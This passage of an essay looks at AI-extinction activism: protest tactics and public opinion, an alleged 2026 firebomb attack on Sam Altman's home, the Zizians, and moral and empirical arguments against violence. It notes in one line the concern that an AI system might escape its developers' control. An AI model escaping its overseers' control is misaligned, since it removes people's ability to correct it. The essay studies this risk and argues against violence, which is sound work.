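A field study by Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found something similar. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted traffic on London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the study had no comparison group unexposed to the protests, so other news may explain part of this small increase.

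*The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), an earlier paper by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reported six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalised property. In five of the six, participants also became less favourable to the cause. These results are compatible with the later ones, because a blockade can make Stop AI less popular and PauseAI more popular. Its net effect on support for an AI ban could be positive or negative.

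None of these experiments was about AI, where there is reason to expect a smaller benefit. A contrast between two groups helps only if people can tell them apart. Friends of the Earth was already well known, but many people who hear about a blockade at OpenAI will never have heard of PauseAI, and some will confuse it with the group behind the blockade.

Stop AI's protests have also reached few people. About 20 members came to its press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to the group's email. If a blockade raised support for PauseAI by five percentage points among people who heard of it, and one person in a hundred heard of it, support in the whole population would rise by 0.05 points. More disruptive tactics would reach more people, but would probably make more of them hostile.

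These studies measured ordinary people's survey responses, usually soon after they read about a protest. A campaign to ban superintelligence needs votes in legislatures and an agreement between governments, and a few points of extra sympathy for a moderate group may not help much with either. PauseAI also can't refuse this kind of help, so if Stop AI has misjudged the public's reaction, both groups are harmed by a protest that PauseAI would have advised against.

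## Individual violence, and whether the belief implies it

A blockade usually leads at worst to a conviction and some lost sympathy, but an attack on a person can kill someone. It also strengthens an old accusation against people who warn about extinction, that anyone who really believed the warnings would turn violent. In April 2026 prosecutors accused a young man who feared AI of trying to kill Sam Altman, and some critics blamed everyone who had issued such warnings.

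### The attack on Altman's home

According to prosecutors, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco on 10 April, setting an outside gate on fire. They say that less than an hour later he tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside. The attack hurt nobody, and officials haven't said whether Altman was at home.

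The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) summarises the federal complaint, which alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled to California to kill Altman and was carrying a document that opposed AI and advocated killing the industry's executives and investors. Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law. State prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026).

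His lawyer, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been in an acute mental health crisis (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026)). His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently developed mental health problems. The judge still considered the defendant a danger to the public and kept him in jail. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and the court ordered a mental health evaluation.

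At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets a California court send a defendant for treatment instead of trial. His lawyers weren't seeking diversion at the time. Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), the latest report, said on 24 October that the defendant had pleaded not guilty to the federal charges too, and the prosecutors' account is still an allegation.

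If that account is right, fear of AI gave him a target. The fear alone may not have been enough to make him attack, but psychosis would not necessarily make it irrelevant. In a 2014 study of 119 people who had planned or carried out terrorist attacks alone or nearly alone, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found a history of mental illness or personality disorder in about a third. Illness and ideology often occur together in such cases, and a court may never establish how much each contributed.

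Moreno-Gama had little known connection with organised campaigning. PauseAI said he had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June the police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped him. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, classed the attack as terrorism but found no organisation behind it.

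The study also covered a shooting in Indianapolis four days earlier. Someone fired 13 shots at city councillor Ron Gibson's front door while he and his eight-year-old son slept, and left a note opposing data centres. Gibson had supported one in his district, and residents who opposed it worried about water, electricity and pollution. Exame reported that the police had arrested nobody. There is no reason to assume the gunman had ever thought about superintelligence.

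Most of the recent threats seem to come from disputes like the one in Indianapolis. According to a CNN investigation relayed in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, police in dozens of American communities received more than 100 calls in a single year about threats connected with data centres. Hardly any led to violence. Attributing all these threats to people who fear extinction would greatly exaggerate how dangerous those people are.

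### The Zizians

People sometimes cite the Zizians, a small group around a blogger who wrote under the name Ziz, as an earlier case in which fear of AI led to killings. Authorities have linked the group's associates to six deaths between 2022 and 2025: two associates, a landlord in California, an associate's parents in Pennsylvania, and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Prosecutors have charged several associates with murder.

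The group emerged from the rationalist community, and Ziz had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area partly out of concern about AI. But its members also held militant views on animal rights, an unusual theory about the two halves of the brain, and a version of decision theory under which they should never give in to threats. Some of them had fallen out bitterly with MIRI and other rationalist organisations, which they accused of misconduct.

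None of the people they allegedly killed was building AI. The landlord had been in a dispute with his tenants over unpaid rent, and the agent died in a shootout after a traffic stop. Beliefs about AI help explain how the members met, and perhaps why they thought their own choices mattered so much, but they don't explain the choice of victims. The group's isolation and its habit of following an argument to any conclusion probably matter more, though six deaths involving a handful of unusual people are very little evidence to generalise from.

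### "If you really believed it"

Well before the attack, people online were telling those who warned about extinction that they would be attacking AI companies if they meant it. Some critics conclude the warnings are insincere, because nearly everyone who gives them is peaceful. Others think the warnings are sincere and that the belief is therefore a threat to public safety.

Both conclusions assume that a person who expects AI to kill everyone soon has good reason to use violence. But that expectation covers only the first two of the six premises in the argument from imminent catastrophe. Someone can be certain of it and still think that violence would fail, backfire or be wrong in any case.

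In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky compares his position to that of a parent whose child may have terminal cancer, and asks how certain the parent would have to be before starting to kill puppies. The probability doesn't matter, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He also asks critics whether they would conclude that superintelligence was never going to happen if they read that he had been arrested for attacking an AI company. Hardly anyone would, yet critics who make the taunt assume that he should expect such an attack to work.

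People often believe that something terrible is happening or will happen without becoming violent. In 1945 many people thought that if every country got nuclear weapons, someone would eventually use them. As Yudkowsky points out, they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to show how frightened they were, because doing so wouldn't have stopped proliferation. Tens of millions of Americans regard abortion as killing a child, and almost none have attacked anyone. But the National Abortion Federation counts 11 murders of clinic staff and others in the United States since 1993, and several of the killers said they were saving the unborn.

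So a frightening belief may well slightly raise the chance that someone who holds it will attack, which is a weaker form of the critics' second conclusion. Suppose that 2 million people come to expect extinction, and that this raises each person's yearly chance of attacking someone from one in 10 million to one in a million. The expected number of attacks rises from one every five years to two a year, which is a serious harm. Yet in any year 999,999 out of a million believers attack nobody, so even though the belief causes violence, knowing that someone holds it would barely help the police decide whom to watch.

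Even if the belief implied violence, that wouldn't make it false. Yudkowsky ridicules the idea that superintelligence must be controllable because somebody might otherwise argue for unlawful force. Whether an AI system will escape its developers' control depends on how it works, not on how people react to the prediction. A critic worried about violence has a reason to ask people to speak carefully about the risk, but that worry isn't evidence about how large the risk is.

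### What advocates say against it

The main campaigning organisations condemned the April attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, head of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation have "no place in the conversation" about AI's future. PauseAI had already rejected all law-breaking, and Stop AI's nonviolence policy covers property as well as people.

Stop AI had already applied that policy to one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. In November 2025 the group said that he had assaulted another member and appeared to have given up on nonviolence, and it warned the police and the AI companies that he might be dangerous. No court has tested these allegations. Kirchner disappeared, and no attack had followed by the next spring. Gill and colleagues found that in 64% of their cases the offender had told family or friends what he intended to do, so a movement willing to report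 one of its own members can sometimes prevent an attack.

The practical reply is that attacking one person or company wouldn't stop AI. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind tomorrow, Yudkowsky writes, his employers would replace him. If one company failed, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed. A local climate campaigner can achieve something even if everyone else carries on, because closing one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is different, because stopping 5% of the research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of the people.

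Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but an attack on an executive or a building wouldn't gain that much time, because a company can replace an executive or repair a building sooner. Only governments, or all the leading companies together, could slow development for that long, and an attack makes it harder to persuade them.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists many ways in which an attack could increase the risk of extinction:

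- Companies might keep more of their research secret and cancel outside audits.
- Managers might treat worried employees as security threats.
- Politicians might refuse to meet anyone associated with the cause, and China might end talks on AI safety.
- Executives who feared for their lives might hurry to finish.

The essay adds that things can always get worse, even for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 98%. An increase to 99% would halve the chance of survival, from 2% to 1%.

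These are mostly predictions, and not all of them look right so far. The essay predicted that a single violent act would get the whole movement labeled extremist, probably permanently. But the employees' letter on pacing AI development came out within four months of the April attack, and the hotline between the United States and China followed. This might have gone differently if the attack had killed someone.

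The prediction that governments would cite violence to justify surveillance has held up better. The journalist Daniel Boguslaw examined more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports by American security agencies on a new threat they call "anti-technology extremism". He discussed them with Hedges in *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*. According to the interview, the agencies consider some activities suspicious that peaceful protesters could easily carry out. Both men are strong critics of these agencies, and they think the category is also a response to lawful protests against data centres. But officials can defend such a category more easily after someone has attacked a chief executive's home.

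A reader of *Rejecting Violence* doubted that the damage would spread, because violent activists would probably form a separate faction, as they did in the environmental movement. That comparison isn't very reassuring, because a small number of arsons and acts of sabotage led to the word "ecoterrorism", which opponents have used against environmentalists who had nothing to do with the attacks. The public is even less likely to tell AI groups apart than environmental ones.

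### Is it enough to say that violence wouldn't work?

*Rejecting Violence* argues from consequences alone. This is an advantage with people who think humanity's survival outweighs every rule, because they won't listen to an appeal to rules but may listen if shown that their plan would make survival less likely.

Another reader pointed out that people who disagree with essays of this kind are unlikely to say so in public, so the author gets no useful criticism and may repeat bad arguments. The author admitted leaving out the opposing case for fear that people would misuse it or mistake it for the author's real view. That was probably wise, but a reader already tempted by violence may notice that the essay gives only one side and give its arguments less weight than they deserve.

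A purely practical objection also gives no reason for restraint to anyone who believes he has found a case where violence would work. He is probably mistaken, because such cases are so rare that even people with good judgement mostly identify false ones. He is also the person least likely to see this, particularly if he is frightened, isolated or ill. An advocate who says only that violence wouldn't work has no further argument to offer him, and may seem to everyone else to be waiting for a better opportunity.

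A moral constraint against killing rules out the plan before anyone estimates its effects. People have a right not to be killed by a stranger who has decided their deaths would be useful, whatever that stranger forecasts.

Morality permits force against a person who threatens others only if the force is necessary and proportionate and has a real prospect of averting the threat. It is easiest to justify against an attacker who is about to strike. Someone might argue that AI developers aren't bystanders and that force against them is defensive, since they are endangering everybody. But an AI executive isn't about to kill anyone. He may sincerely believe that he is making the technology safer, many experts agree with him, and if he were gone somebody else would do his job. An attack also endangers people who make no decisions about AI, such as the guard whom Moreno-Gama allegedly tried to kill.

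This answer still depends partly on who would replace the executive, but a further objection does not. Where there are courts and legislatures, a private person has no authority to judge and punish others in secret for a danger that the public is still debating. The proposals to enforce a treaty by lawful force at least leave the decision to use force to governments that have to explain themselves. Even a threshold deontologist would need to know that the act would prevent the disaster, and no private attacker could know that about AI.

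### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

Yudkowsky supports his practical case by saying that statistics show nonviolent movements succeed more often. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compare 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

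Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the higher success rate of nonviolent campaigns mainly to participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, roughly four times as many as the average violent one, because far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army. Large campaigns include people with friends and relatives in the government, police and army, who may then refuse orders.

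Critics of the comparison argue that movements may take up arms because they face an especially brutal government, and would have lost whatever they did. Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for the type of government and how repressive it was, but no set of controls is complete. Historians are also likely to overlook nonviolent campaigns that failed early. If 53 of 100 recorded nonviolent campaigns succeeded, it would take 104 forgotten failures to bring the success rate down to 26%. That many seems unlikely, but a smaller number could make the gap look much larger than it is.

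The line between violent and nonviolent campaigns is blurred. Many mass movements that researchers class as nonviolent included some rioting. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were associated with political liberalisation in undemocratic countries. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that fewer than 34% had succeeded since 2010, though only 8% of violent ones had.

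Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) is closer to the AI case because it concerns public opinion in a democracy. It compares how American counties voted in presidential elections with nearby Black protests in the 1960s. Nonviolent protests, particularly those that police or vigilantes attacked, drew sympathetic news coverage, and the Democratic vote share in nearby counties rose by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. When protesters were violent, the press wrote more about crime and disorder.

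Counties with riots might have voted differently even without them, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the riots' effect. In April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., riots were less likely where it rained. Rain that month shouldn't have affected how people voted in November except through the riots. He estimated that the violence moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which was probably enough to decide a close election.

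That range is wide, so the estimate is uncertain, and the method fails if rainfall was connected with voting in some other way. Riots also don't always have this effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found in 2019 that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot.

All of these studies are about crowds, so research on terrorism may be a better guide to an attack by one person on a private home. In 2006, Max Abrahms examined 28 groups on the US government's list of foreign terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved 7% of their 42 policy aims. The groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst. His sample may understate how often terrorism succeeds, since groups that win tend to leave such lists, and Robert Pape had argued in 2003 that suicide campaigns often won concessions. But those campaigns mostly tried to make a foreign army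 leave, a demand that one government can meet by itself. A campaign against superintelligence needs rival governments to agree on new laws and enforce them for decades.

I think the evidence favours nonviolence, but less strongly than the 53% and 26% figures suggest, because no study covers a movement like this one. The explanation for the difference applies best to this case. A worldwide ban needs majorities in legislatures and the cooperation of officials and engineers, and an attack is likely to frighten all of them off.

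### Apocalyptic language

Altman wrote a blog post after the attack, which SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) quoted at length. He said he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also wrote that fear about AI was justified and that much of the criticism of his industry was sincere. He seems to have meant the words of a recent magazine profile of him, though others made the same complaint about predictions of extinction.

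The case for restraint is that a warning reaches everyone, including people who are already unwell or looking for a cause. Susan Benesch, who studies what she calls dangerous speech, has found that leaders who incite mass violence typically tell their audience that another group is a mortal threat to it. Telling people that AI will kill their children isn't incitement, but telling them that five named men are about to murder their children comes much closer. A speaker can give the same warning about the technology without singling out people for listeners to hate.

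People who favour frank warning reply that if the danger is real, hiding it puts far more lives at risk than one disturbed listener could. Legislators can't act on a risk that nobody describes to them honestly. And if peaceful groups went silent, frightened people would still hear about catastrophe from the heads of AI companies, but not from anyone who could give them something lawful to do about it.

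AI companies' optimism may also contribute. In July, Combs (2026) reported in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that talk of AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. An executive who says nobody can stop AI does as much to encourage the belief that lawful means won't work as a campaigner who says everyone is doomed.

Research shows that speech can cause violence under some conditions. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive a radio station's broadcasts during the 1994 genocide with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10% of participation in the killing to the broadcasts. But the station was openly calling for murder, with the support of the government and armed militias, and other scholars think he overestimated its influence. In survey experiments published in 2014, Nathan Kalmoe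 found that mildly violent political metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. The metaphors had little effect on everyone else, and Kalmoe measured attitudes, which are a poor guide to action. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, who study radicalisation, stress that the great majority of people with extreme opinions never act violently.

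None of this shows whether an accurate warning about a technology makes anyone violent. Attacks are so rare that researchers would struggle to find out. Suppose there would be an average of one attack a year without the warnings and two with them. Even without the warnings, about a quarter of years would have two or more attacks by chance, so detecting a doubling would take many years of data. Anyone who claims to know that apocalyptic language caused the April attack, or that it had no effect, is going beyond the evidence.

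Speakers can still be careful without concealing what they believe. They can give their real probability, including their doubts, and describe the developers as people who may be making a terrible mistake. They can also say what a worried person can lawfully do. If a campaigner only tells a frightened audience that it has two years left, the listeners have to work out for themselves what follows from that.
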